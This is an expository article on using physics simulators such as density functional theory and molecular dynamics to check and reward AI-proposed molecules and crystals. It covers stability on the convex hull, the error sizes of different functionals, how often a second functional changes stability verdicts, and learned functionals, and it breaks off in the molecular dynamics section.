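# Physics simulators as verifiers for AI in chemistry and materials science

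## What does a physics simulator check, and why use one as a verifier?

Physics simulators in chemistry and materials science are programs that use the laws governing electrons and nuclei to predict how a group of atoms will behave. Chemists have long used them to explain measurements and to choose which compounds to make. AI systems now propose molecules and crystals far faster than laboratories can test them, and researchers also use simulators to check these proposals automatically. In some projects, the AI system learns from the simulator's score as well.

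Physics simulators are appealing as verifiers mainly because they are fast. An AI system that writes mathematics or software can get feedback within seconds. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, and a unit test runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected one. There is no equivalent check for a new crystal, which somebody has to make and then measure.

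*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make 34 compounds that computational databases list as stable or nearly stable. The researchers chose arc melting, which fuses pieces of the pure elements with an electric arc, because it is cheap and quick by the standards of the field. The melting takes only minutes, in three to five melts of 15 to 30 seconds each. But they first had to clean and weigh the reactive metals and protect them from air, and they held some samples at 1000 °C for a week in sealed silica tubes. They then used X-ray diffraction, which gives evidence of how the atoms are arranged, and fitted each pattern to candidate structures. For three of the 34 samples, they still could not tell from the fits whether the predicted structure had formed, in two cases because iron and cobalt scatter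 X-rays almost identically. Harder syntheses, or tests of properties that only show up in a working device, can take months.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks true quality with little noise, and it ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Laboratory synthesis is slow and hard to run in parallel. Simulators do much better on both counts and also produce a graded score. Most of the trouble with using them as verifiers comes from how closely that score tracks what people care about.

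### Verifiers, rewards and reinforcement learning

A verifier is a procedure that scores a proposed answer without a human judging it. Some verifiers give much stronger evidence than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks proof assistants highest, then executable tests and physical experiments, with learned models that stand in for a check well below. A passing unit test shows that the program behaves as the test requires on that input, while a learned model's confidence only means that similar cases often turned out right. The survey groups simulators with executable tests, which is fair for a chip design but seems too high a ranking for a new crystal, because the simulator's equations are approximate.

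A reward is a number that a learning system is trained to maximize. Any verifier can supply one. A proof checker gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, while a simulator can give a graded score, such as one that rises as the calculated energy of a proposed compound falls. Training raises the reward whether or not it measures what the designers wanted.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) used it to train language models to write programs that solve physical equations such as those of fluid flow. For each problem, the model writes a group of programs. The verifier runs them and scores each result against a trusted numerical solution that the model never sees. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from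 each program's reward. If four programs earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.3, so the update makes the last one more likely and the other three less likely. After many rounds, the model writes better programs at the first attempt. The trained model's programs had 38% lower error with this graded reward than with one that recorded only whether a program ran and returned valid output.

### From atoms to energies

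Simulators for molecules and materials mostly work at the scale of atoms. The input is the element and position of each atom, plus the dimensions of the repeating cell for a crystal. The output is the energy of that arrangement and the force on every atom. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, writes the energy as a function E(R) of the atomic positions R and treats it as the idea that unites the field's methods. If energy is pictured as height on a landscape, the force on an atom is the downhill slope, F = −dE/dR, and structures that can persist lie at the bottoms of valleys. Most checks therefore begin with a relaxation, in which the program moves the atoms along the forces until the forces nearly vanish.

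Yang points out that a total energy means little by itself. Researchers get useful quantities by comparing two or more total energies. To judge whether a compound is stable, they compare its energy with the energies of the substances it could turn into. To find how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein, or one layer of graphene to another, they calculate the energy of the pair and subtract the energies of the separate parts.

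Stiffness comes from deforming the crystal slightly in the computer and seeing how steeply the energy climbs. For a small strain ε in a cell of volume V,

E(ε) ≈ E(0) + ½ C V ε²,

where C is the stiffness. The slope of this curve, divided by the volume, is the stress, and *PFT* (2026), a paper on fast substitutes for quantum calculations, obtains stress from the energy in the same way.

Calculating a reaction rate requires one more point on the energy landscape, the top of the lowest pass between the valley of the starting materials and the valley of the products. The height of this pass above the starting materials is the energy barrier, Eₐ. The rate varies roughly as exp(−Eₐ/kT), where kT is the thermal energy at temperature T, so a modest error in the barrier causes a large error in the rate.

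The programs differ in how they obtain the energy. Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method. Its usual form, which *Machine Learning Hamiltonians are Accurate Energy-Force Predictors* (2026) summarizes, replaces the real electrons with fictitious ones that do not interact but have the same density in space. An added term for the remaining electron interactions accounts for what this substitution misses. Nobody knows the exact form of that term, so researchers choose among many approximations, called functionals. More exact quantum methods, such as coupled cluster theory, treat the interactions between electrons explicitly, but they require so much computation that researchers mostly reserve them for small molecules and for checking DFT.

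Molecular dynamics (MD) uses the forces on atoms to move them through time in very short steps. It can show a liquid flowing or an ion drifting through a battery material at a chosen temperature. The forces can come from DFT, but DFT takes so much computation that such runs are limited to small systems or short times, according to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026). Longer runs use simple fitted formulas, called force fields, or a learned potential, which is a neural network trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces much faster.

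Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, a collection of short chapters on AI in science, describe these methods as a rough chain in which quantum chemistry supports DFT, DFT supports molecular dynamics, and molecular dynamics supports models of bulk matter. Errors pass along the chain, so a learned potential that reproduced its DFT training data perfectly would also reproduce DFT's errors. Ding and colleagues add that a learned potential shifts the work of checking without removing it, since somebody still has to rerun the more exact calculation on the cases that matter. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) concludes that a discovery system has to divide its checking budget between quick, approximate tests and more demanding, accurate ones.

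### Formation energy and the convex hull

Stability is the property that verifiers for crystals most often score, and it takes two steps. The formation energy of a compound is its energy relative to its pure elements. For a compound with l atoms of A, m of B and n of C, N atoms in all, Yang gives it as

E_f = [E(compound) − l·E(A) − m·E(B) − n·E(C)] / N,

with each element in its standard form, for example solid silicon or oxygen gas. Researchers usually quote it in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than the separate elements.

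Comparing a compound only with its pure elements is a weak test of stability, because the compound can also break up into other compounds. Suppose two invented elements, A and B, form a known compound, AB, with a calculated formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and a new candidate, A₃B, has −0.20 eV per atom. Pure elements have a formation energy of zero by definition, so the candidate looks stable against A and B. But its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total energy of 2 × (−0.50) + 2 × 0 = −1.00 eV. As A₃B, they have a total energy of 4 × (−0.20) = −0.80 eV. The candidate would therefore release 0.20 eV, or 0.05 eV per atom, by breaking up into AB and A.

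The same result comes from a graph of every known phase's formation energy against its proportion of B. Straight segments join the lowest points to form a line that bends only upward and has no phase below it. This line is the convex hull, the lowest energy that any known phase or mixture of phases can reach at each composition. A₃B is one quarter B, halfway along the segment from A (at 0) to AB (at −0.50), so the hull there lies at −0.25 eV per atom. The candidate's energy above the hull is therefore 0.05 eV per atom. A phase with a value of zero is predicted to be stable. With three elements the line becomes a surface, as in the lithium–iron–oxygen example in the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams*, the documentation of a large public database of calculated materials.

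*A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) compared formation energy with the energy of decomposition into competing phases for 85,014 crystalline solids in the Materials Project and found effectively no correlation. A verifier that rewarded low formation energy would mostly favour compounds of elements that bond strongly to each other, and many of those compounds would still decompose into other phases.

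The hull also depends on which competing compounds are included. If somebody later finds a compound A₂B at −0.40 eV per atom, the hull at A₃B drops from −0.25 to −0.30, and the candidate is then 0.10 above it even though its own energy hasn't changed. Public databases hold different candidate structures and sometimes different energies for the same composition, so a compound's distance from the hull can differ between them. Of the 31 compounds on the list of Di Gianluca and colleagues that appear in more than one database, 14 lie below the hull of competing compositions in one database and above it in another.

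A compound above the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, has a slightly higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure but lasts indefinitely. Researchers call compounds slightly above the hull metastable and often set the limit at 0.1 eV per atom, as *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) does in a search for layered carbides and related materials. This limit is a convention, and many compounds below it have never formed in a laboratory.

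Chemists who work on molecules usually give energies in kilocalories per mole. One eV per atom equals 96.485 kilojoules per mole of atoms, the conversion that *ORCHID* (2026) uses to compare calculated and measured energies, and a kilocalorie is 4.184 kilojoules, so 1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV. An error of 1 kcal/mol against experiment is called chemical accuracy. The thermal energy kT at room temperature is about 26 meV, so by the rate formula an error of 1 kcal/mol in a barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 0.1 eV changes it almost fiftyfold. Yang puts a carbon–carbon single bond at around 90 kcal/mol and the attraction between two benzene molecules at only 2.5 to 3.0, so an error of 1 kcal/mol is about 1% of the bond energy but a third or more of the attraction. Molecular energies normally refer to a whole molecule or reaction and crystal energies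 to a single atom, so they must be converted before they are compared. An error of 43 meV per atom in A₃B is 172 meV per formula unit, or about 4 kcal/mol.

### Why a simulated pass is not a proof

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers (2026)* describes mathematics as the only field whose theories follow from axioms fixed in advance, which is why a single framework can state and check its theorems. Chemical claims are about matter, and no set of axioms settles them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction within computational work. Anyone can rerun a numerical result if the code survives, but deciding whether a physical approximation holds in a given case takes expert judgment. A DFT calculation may therefore be repeatable and still be wrong about the compound. *Sim2Science*, a 2026 workshop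 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the premise that a learning method coupled to a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator, even if the learning part is perfect.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what an experiment measures. It has three sources, which need different remedies.

Approximate equations are the most familiar source of error. DFT has systematic errors, and Nikita Kazeev's chapter in the roadmap by Dale and colleagues divides them into two kinds. Some come from the functional itself, and others arise when an approximate functional produces a qualitatively wrong distribution of electrons. A learned potential adds its own errors. More computing power helps here, because researchers can repeat a doubtful calculation with a more exact method if the system is small enough.

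Simulating an idealized system can mislead even when the equations are good. The hulls in the large databases describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, and nobody makes materials under those conditions. Temperature alone can change which compounds are most stable. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) reports that chemists have made the vanadium oxides V₃O₅ and V₆O₁₁, although they lie 0.08 and 0.05 eV per atom, respectively, above the zero-temperature hull. The paper adds the effects of temperature and gas pressure to the calculation and finds conditions under which compounds above that hull become stable. The correction is rough, with an average error of 270 K in the predicted transition temperatures between phases.

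Real crystals are also less ordered than calculated ones. In site disorder, two or more elements share one kind of position at random, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half of the entries in the main database of experimental inorganic structures show some form of it. Disorder raises the entropy, which lowers the free energy more at higher temperatures. If two elements mix in equal parts on a site, the ideal entropy of mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each atom on that site, or about 76 meV at 1000 °C. That is more than the 50 meV per atom that separated the invented A₃B from its hull, and in many cases it is enough to make the disordered version form instead. Researchers can model disorder and defects, but this requires much larger simulation cells and therefore more computation.

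The third source is asking the wrong question. A researcher may calculate the energy of the right structure very accurately and still learn nothing about how to make it, so a better functional doesn't help. Kazeev writes in the roadmap that DFT stability indicates only that a material will not spontaneously decompose, not whether it can be made from available ingredients under conditions a laboratory can reach. Crystal growth and sintering take far too long, and involve too many phases at once, to simulate atom by atom. Some models skip the atomic detail, but *Beyond Structure* (2026), a paper on predicting synthesis, finds them computationally demanding, hard to set up for unfamiliar chemistries and often poor at predicting results for them.

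Whether a material is useful is a further question. Kazeev observes that designers give generative models targets such as the band gap, the energy range that electrons in a solid cannot occupy, because the numbers are available rather than because they correspond well to the material's purpose. The properties that matter in use, such as strength or catalytic activity, take a lot of computation even with DFT. They also tend to depend on features that idealized crystals lack. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) points out that doping, disorder, defects and the arrangement of grains influence the behaviour of most materials in practical use, and sometimes determine it fully. A useful material must also survive outside the calculation. Halide perovskites, studied for years as solar-cell materials, degrade by oxidation, which a hull drawn only from the perovskite's own elements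 cannot show. Yang advises calculating the energies of the degradation reactions as well.

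## How accurate is density functional theory?

Most energies in the large materials databases come from DFT, so its errors affect almost every automatic check on a crystal. The size of these errors depends on the quantity being calculated. PBE, the most widely used functional for solids, has an average error of 164 meV per atom in formation energies but only about 70 meV per atom in decomposition energies, which determine stability.

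### From many electrons to one density

The exact quantum description of a molecule is its wavefunction, which depends on the positions of all its electrons. Water has ten electrons, so its wavefunction has 30 coordinates, and storing it with ten grid points per coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. The electron density, which gives the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, depends on three coordinates however many electrons the molecule has.

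In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density alone fixes the lowest energy of a set of electrons. A rule that takes a whole function, such as the density ρ, and returns a number is a functional, hence the method's name. A year later, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the idea practical by introducing the fictitious, non-interacting electrons. They split the energy into four parts:

E[ρ] = T[ρ] + E_nuc[ρ] + E_H[ρ] + E_xc[ρ].

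T is the kinetic energy of the fictitious electrons, E_nuc is their attraction to the nuclei, and E_H is the classical electrostatic repulsion of the electron cloud with itself. Programs can calculate all three. The exchange-correlation energy, E_xc, covers everything else. It accounts for how electrons avoid one another, and it corrects E_H for wrongly including each electron's repulsion of itself. E_xc is a small part of the total energy, but bond energies are small differences between totals, so errors in E_xc matter a great deal.

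The proof shows that an exact functional exists and has the same form for every substance, but it does not give a usable formula. Calculating the exact value for an arbitrary density would mean solving the many-electron problem that the method is meant to avoid. Researchers know some facts about the exact functional, such as how its value must change when the density is squeezed uniformly. They build approximations that respect these facts, fit approximations to accurate data, or do both. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of approximations in use.

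A calculation is circular, because the fictitious electrons move in a potential that depends on the density, and the density comes from those same electrons. The program therefore iterates:

1. It guesses a density, often by adding up the densities of separate atoms.
2. From this density it computes the potential that each fictitious electron feels.
3. It solves the one-electron equations, which give a set of orbitals and their energies.
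4. It fills the lowest orbitals with the available electrons and adds up their contributions to get a new density.
5. It mixes the new density with the old one and returns to step 2, until the energy stops changing.

In *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026) stopped their molecular calculations when the energy changed by less than about 3 millionths of an eV between rounds, and allowed at most 200 rounds. A relaxation repeats these rounds each time the program moves the atoms. The energy can converge to within millionths of an eV and still be wrong by tenths of an eV, so convergence doesn't show that a result is accurate.

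### Functionals and the Hubbard U

Researchers arrange functionals on a scale called Jacob's ladder, where each higher rung uses more ingredients and usually more computation. The simplest functionals use only the density at each point. PBE, published in 1996, also uses how steeply the density changes there. SCAN and r2SCAN add the kinetic energy of the orbitals at each point, which helps distinguish types of bonding. Hybrids, such as B3LYP for molecules and HSE06 for solids, replace part of the approximate exchange energy with an exact expression calculated from the orbitals.

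PBE binds the atoms in solids too weakly, which makes bonds too long, crystals too soft and formation energies too small (Haxhijaj, Riemelmoser and Pasquarello, 2026, *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids*). SCAN corrects much of this, but its results are sensitive to numerical settings. r2SCAN is a smoothed version that keeps 16 of the 17 known constraints that SCAN satisfies. It takes about four times as much computation as PBE, and hybrids take even more. Hybrids also describe metals poorly, which leaves no obvious choice for a molecule reacting on a metal surface. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) aims to solve this problem.

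Many databases add a further correction. In PBE, an electron still partly repels itself, so the calculation spreads electrons out too much. The error is worst for the d electrons of metals such as iron in an oxide, which in reality stay close to one atom. The Hubbard U correction adds an energy penalty for half-filled orbitals. In its common form, the penalty is

E_U = (U/2) Σ n(1 − n),

where n is the filling of each localized orbital, between 0 and 1. An orbital that is full or empty costs nothing, and one that is half full costs U/8, or 0.5 eV if U is 4 eV. Researchers usually choose U for each element by fitting to experiment, and the right value depends on the functional.

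The Materials Project applies a U to eight metals (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten), and only in oxides and fluorides. It adds fitted corrections so that energies calculated with and without a U can be placed on one convex hull. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r²SCAN stability verdicts*, stresses that a "PBE" label in such a database refers to this whole procedure. Warford, Thiemann and Csányi object that the procedure puts two incompatible energy scales in one dataset, since iron gets a U in an oxide but not in a boride.

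### Errors by quantity

The table gives average absolute errors. The reference values for the solids are experimental, and those for the molecules come mostly from quantum calculations much more accurate than DFT.

| Quantity | Test set | PBE | SCAN | r2SCAN | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (meV/atom) | 1,234 solids | 164 | – | 87 | Huang and colleagues |
| Decomposition energy (meV/atom) | 646 reactions | 70 | 59 | – | Bartel and colleagues, cited by Aduru |
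| Band gap (eV) | 24 solids | 1.68 | 1.29 | 1.26 | Adhikari and colleagues |
| Spacing of the crystal lattice (Å) | 20 solids | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.029 | Adhikari and colleagues |
| Energy to split a molecule into atoms (kcal/mol) | 200 molecules | 18.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | Adhikari and colleagues |
| Reaction barrier (kcal/mol) | 68 reactions | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | Adhikari and colleagues |

The formation energies come from *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (Shintani, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives similar errors for r2SCAN, 80 and 84 meV per atom for two groups of crystals, or about twice chemical accuracy. Part of the difference comes from comparing calculations for motionless atoms at absolute zero with measurements that refer to room temperature, rather than from the functional.

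Errors in computed band gaps are large enough to miss many design targets. PBE's average error exceeds the band gap of silicon, which is about 1.1 eV. On one set of 15 semiconductors, HSE06 has an error of 0.15 to 0.17 eV, compared with 0.92 eV for PBE. On another set of 14 solids that includes insulators with very wide gaps, HSE06's average error is 1.02 eV. A hybrid functional such as HSE06 is therefore a good check on a proposed semiconductor but a weaker one on an insulator.

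### Why better formation energies need not give better verdicts

Moving from PBE to r2SCAN nearly halves the error in formation energies, but moving from PBE to the closely related SCAN cuts the error in decomposition energies by only about a sixth. The difference comes from error cancellation. A formation energy compares a compound with its pure elements, which can be very different kinds of matter. For an oxide, it compares an ionic solid with a metal and oxygen gas. PBE binds oxygen molecules too strongly, so it makes every oxide look less stable than it is. This error drops out of the decomposition energy when an oxide can only break up into other oxides, because the comparison then involves no oxygen gas.

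The cancellation is exact when the energy error per atom depends only on the element, not on the phase. If a functional shifts the energy of every atom of element e by δₑ, a compound with a fraction xₑ of each element shifts by Σ xₑδₑ per atom. Any mixture of competing phases with the same overall composition shifts by the same amount, so the energy above the hull does not change.

An error that affects only one phase does not cancel. The invented compound A₃B, 50 meV per atom above its hull, would decompose into one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. If a functional makes pure A 40 meV per atom too stable but treats the two compounds correctly, the total energy of the products comes out 80 meV too low. Spread over four atoms, this moves A₃B from 50 to 70 meV per atom above the hull. The same can happen with real materials, since a functional that makes metallic iron too stable makes every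 compound that decomposes into it look less stable.

To upgrade PBE data with little computation, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the difference between PBE and r2SCAN formation energies, using 380,190 crystal structures calculated with both functionals. On structures held out of training, its average error was 14.3 meV per atom. They then drew hulls for six pairs of elements. PBE and r2SCAN gave different stability results for eight phases, and the corrected energies matched the r2SCAN result for six of them. But the correction also put the molybdenum chloride MoCl₄ on the hull, while in r2SCAN it lies 116 meV per atom above. A correction with a small average error can still be far off for a single phase, and that is enough to change the hull.

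A better functional can still correct important predictions. In the same study, PBE without a U correction placed Fe₂O₃, the main compound in rust, 17 meV per atom above the hull, while r2SCAN placed it on the hull. For the reaction of barium oxide with titanium dioxide, PBE favours Ba₂TiO₄, while r2SCAN and experiment both favour BaTiO₃. But Aduru reports that, in a 2023 study by Kothakonda and colleagues, PBE was slightly more accurate than r2SCAN on 233 decompositions into other compounds.

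Density functional theory can get the small energy differences between two forms of one element wrong. White tin turns into brittle grey tin below 13 °C, and the measured energy difference between them is about 15 meV. Haxhijaj and colleagues found that the r2SCAN functional matches SCAN on the stiffness and vibrations of carbon, silicon, germanium and tin, and that both come close to a hybrid functional. But r2SCAN does much worse than SCAN on the transitions between the two forms of tin and of germanium, so its good results on stiffness did not predict its accuracy on these transitions.

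### From errors to probabilities and rates

An energy error becomes easier to interpret as a probability. Suppose DFT places a new compound 20 meV per atom below the hull of its competitors, and suppose that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 70 meV per atom. The compound is truly stable unless the calculation has flattered it by more than 20 meV. The probability is

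P = Φ(20/70) = Φ(0.286) ≈ 0.61,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is only a little better than a coin toss. The same formula gives A₃B, 50 meV above its hull, a 24% chance of being stable after all. For a 95% chance, a compound would have to lie 115 meV per atom below the hull. Few candidates have that much room. Among the four-element oxides of 3d metals (scandium to zinc) that Aduru studied, the median was about 21 meV below.

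Treating 70 meV as the standard deviation understates the error. The figure from Bartel and colleagues is an average absolute error, which for a normal distribution corresponds to a standard deviation of about 88 meV and lowers the probability to 0.59. The formula also assumes that stable and unstable compounds were equally plausible before the calculation, but usually most candidates are unstable. If the true energies in a pool of candidates are centred on 50 meV above the hull, with a standard deviation of 70 meV, the probability for the same compound falls to about 0.38. These figures are averages over many chemistries, and errors can be much smaller when a compound and its competitors have similar bonding.

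Reaction rates are less forgiving. By the rate formula, an error of 0.2 eV in a barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature (kT = 0.0257 eV) by a factor of

exp(0.2/0.0257) ≈ 2,400.

If DFT overestimates a reaction barrier by 0.2 eV, a reaction that takes an hour at room temperature would appear to take a hundred days. At 1000 °C, the same error changes the rate only about sixfold. The r2SCAN functional's average error for barriers is 6.9 kcal/mol, or about 0.30 eV, which changes the rate by a factor of about 100,000 at room temperature. DFT is more reliable for comparing rates than for predicting absolute ones. If it puts the barriers on two similar catalysts 0.2 eV too low, it still correctly predicts which one is faster and by how much.

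### How often a second functional changes the verdict

The largest published test of how much stability predictions depend on the method uses data from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that proposed crystals with neural networks and checked them with DFT. In 2023 the project reported 381,000 new crystals on the convex hull, using the Materials Project's PBE recipe. The team recalculated some of them with r2SCAN and released the results. Aduru analysed all 139,541 recalculated materials and counted how many had changed from stable to unstable, meaning that they had a positive decomposition energy under r2SCAN.

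The overall rate was 13.0%, close to what GNoME's own team had reported, but it varied widely with composition. Among four-element materials, the verdict changed for 4.0% of intermetallics (compounds made only of metals) with no 3d metal or lanthanide (the elements from lanthanum to lutetium), and for 30.7% of oxides with a 3d metal but no lanthanide. By element, the rate was highest for iron (42.8%), followed by cobalt (33.2%), chromium (30.7%) and manganese (25.2%). On average, r2SCAN moved the 3d oxides up by 14.7 meV per atom and the intermetallics down by 8.9, but individual shifts varied much more, with standard deviations of 24 to 56 meV in the groups Aduru compared.

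Aduru found that the Hubbard U, which the PBE labels include and the r2SCAN energies do not, cannot fully explain why iron-containing materials changed verdict more often than iron-free ones. The gap was only 5 percentage points in oxides, where iron receives a U, but 41 points in borides, carbides and silicides, where it does not. Magnetism is a more likely cause, though Aduru did not test it. Earlier studies found that r2SCAN overestimates the magnetic moment of iron by 24%, and a functional that overestimates magnetism will shift the energies of metallic iron compounds and their competitors by different amounts.

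Distance from the hull also matters. Among 3d oxides, the verdict changed for 40.1% of those within 10 meV per atom of the PBE hull, compared with 11.1% of those 50 to 100 meV below it. Chemistry still mattered at a given distance, since the verdict changed for only 15.9% of intermetallics without a 3d metal within 10 meV of the hull. After Aduru adjusted for distance, materials with one of the eight U metals still had 3.4 times the odds of a changed verdict.

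These patterns can help a database maintainer who can recalculate only some entries with r2SCAN. Aduru estimated how often verdicts change for each type of chemistry on half of the structural families and tested the ranking on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. Recalculating a random 20% of entries would find about 20% of the changed verdicts. Choosing the chemistries with the highest rates finds 37.6%, choosing the entries closest to the hull finds 40.4%, and combining the two finds 45.8%. Chemistry alone is therefore a worse guide than distance from the hull, which is already in the database, but using both finds about five percentage points more than distance alone. If the maintainer recalculates half of the entries, the combined ranking finds 84.0% of the changes, against 77.0% for distance alone.

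These comparisons measure how much two methods disagree, not how accurate either one is. When r2SCAN reverses a result, either functional may be wrong. Its results for the iron borides, for example, are doubtful because it has trouble with magnetism. The functionals may also share an error when they agree. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the functional, because the r2SCAN calculations also relaxed the structures again and could use slightly different atomic data.

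The failure rates also depend on which competing materials are counted. Against a fuller hull that includes other databases and, as Aduru reads the documentation, GNoME's own crystals, 25.8% of materials fail instead of 13.0%, and the rates for the two extreme groups become 14.5% and 37.4%. The team recalculated only 229 of the 177,392 five-element crystals, which make up 32% of the public release and are where GNoME's claims are boldest.

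### Learned and agent-designed functionals

Skala, which appeared in June 2025, is Microsoft Research's attempt to learn the unknown functional from data. At each point in space, it starts from the same kind of inputs as r2SCAN. A neural network then passes information between nearby points through the atomic nuclei, so the energy at one point can depend on the density elsewhere, as it must in the exact functional. Luise and colleagues trained the first version on about 150,000 reaction energies computed with coupled cluster theory or more accurate methods. More than half were the energies needed to split small molecules into atoms.

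Skala's developers removed molecules that overlapped with their test sets from the training data, because DM21, an earlier learned functional, had trained on all of one standard test. On that test, which has 200 small molecules, Skala's error was close to 1 kcal/mol, about half that of the best hybrid. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* announced a second version, Skala-1.1, in August 2026, trained on 2.5 times as much data. Its weighted average error on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets covering reactions, barriers and weak attractions, is 2.8 kcal/mol. This is lower than the error of the leading hybrids, and Skala-1.1 needs roughly as much compute as r2SCAN. The weighting magnifies errors on sets where the energies are small, so 2.8 kcal/mol is not the typical error of a reaction energy and does not compare directly with the 1 kcal/mol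 of chemical accuracy.

Skala has so far been strongest on molecules made of light elements. Training data for solids are much harder to obtain, and Skala has been trained on little transition-metal data. Luise and colleagues report that it performs about as well as established functionals on selected transition-metal tests. Support for crystals is recent. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends it to condensed matter in a widely used simulation program. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) describes applying Skala without retraining to the band gaps of solids and to the energies that hold molecular crystals together. The results are encouraging, but neither application tests the convex hull of an inorganic compound.

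Adhikari and colleagues instead had AI agents add terms to r2SCAN's formula to increase its band gaps, which are too small. The agents could choose from 168 terms, which allowed about 800,000 combinations. One language-model agent proposed combinations, a second criticized them, and an ordinary program checked each against known constraints on the exact functional. The agents were given no data on real molecules or solids with chemical bonds. They maximized a mathematical property of the formula that other researchers had linked to larger band gaps.

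The best result, r2SCAN+, lowers the average band-gap error on the 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 eV and the reaction-barrier error from 6.9 to 5.8 kcal/mol. However, it raises the lattice-spacing error from 0.029 to 0.075 Å, which is worse than PBE's. The search objective did not include lattice spacing. LAK, a recent functional designed by people, is more accurate on semiconductors, with an error of 0.18 eV on the set of 15, compared with 0.39 eV for r2SCAN+.

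The agents' contribution is less clear. Adhikari and colleagues also ran a random search over the same menu. On the target property, the agents improved on r2SCAN by 33%, against 26% for the random search, and they wasted fewer proposals. But the best random formula had a band-gap error of 1.02 eV, nearly the same as the agents' formula, and a slightly lower error on 329 molecular energies (4.37 kcal/mol against 4.42). Much of the improvement seems to come from the template that the researchers designed, which both searches used.

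### Where DFT still fails

PBE and similar functionals miss most of the weak, long-range attraction between molecules, called dispersion. Shintani and colleagues compared published PBE results with experiment for molecules sticking to metal surfaces, the first step in much of catalysis. In 13 cases where dispersion dominates, PBE made the binding too weak by 0.47 eV on average. In 23 cases where the molecule forms a chemical bond with the surface, PBE made it too strong by 0.18 eV. Adding a standard dispersion formula improves predictions for the weakly bound molecules but worsens them for the strongly bound ones if the functional already overbinds them.

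Strongly correlated electrons are a deeper problem. In most molecules, one arrangement of electrons in orbitals is a good first description. In others, several arrangements have almost the same energy and the true state mixes them, which common functionals handle badly. The test of splitting energies includes 17 such molecules among its 200. r2SCAN's average error is 3.6 kcal/mol on the other 183 and 11.5 kcal/mol on these 17. r2SCAN+ reduces the error on the 17 to 6.4 kcal/mol but does slightly worse than r2SCAN on the rest, so all of its improvement on the test comes from the 17.

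In solids, the problem appears mostly in compounds of transition metals and rare earths, including many magnets and battery materials. Adding a Hubbard U correction helps, but a U value fitted for one functional does not carry over to another. Shintani and colleagues say that their r2SCAN-based learned potential still needs its own U values to handle oxides of these metals. Newer functionals can also introduce errors. Aduru notes that SCAN and r2SCAN make Cu²⁺ too stable relative to Cu⁺, while the older PBE with a U does not.

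Checking against a more exact method is also hardest here. Ordinary coupled cluster theory starts from a single arrangement of electrons, so it loses accuracy in the same cases. Luise and colleagues say a shortage of accurate reference data for such systems is a main obstacle to extending Skala. For rare earths, researchers often avoid the difficulty by freezing the 4f electrons into the atom's core. This keeps the calculation stable but cannot describe changes in how many electrons take part in bonding. An and colleagues (2026) left 142 rare-earth compounds out of the stability screen that Aduru describes.

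## What does molecular dynamics add, and how far can it be trusted?

Many useful properties, such as how fast an ion crosses a battery material or how tightly a drug binds to a protein, depend on how atoms move. The DFT energies behind a convex hull leave out this motion, and molecular dynamics (MD) adds it. Researchers have tested MD most thoroughly on drug binding, where the best calculations differ from measurement by about 1.25 kcal/mol. Two laboratory methods typically differ from each other by about 0.9 kcal/mol.

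### The algorithm

An MD program treats atoms as particles that obey Newton's laws. It starts with a position and a velocity for every atom in a box, which repeats in all directions so that the material has no surface. The program then repeats a short cycle:

1. It computes the force F on each atom from the current positions.
2. It moves each atom to x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)Δt + ½(F/m)Δt², where v is the atom's velocity and m its mass.
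3. It computes the forces at the new positions.
4. It updates each velocity with the average of the old and new forces, and returns to step 2.

Most programs also adjust the velocities to hold a chosen temperature, and the size of the box to hold a chosen pressure.

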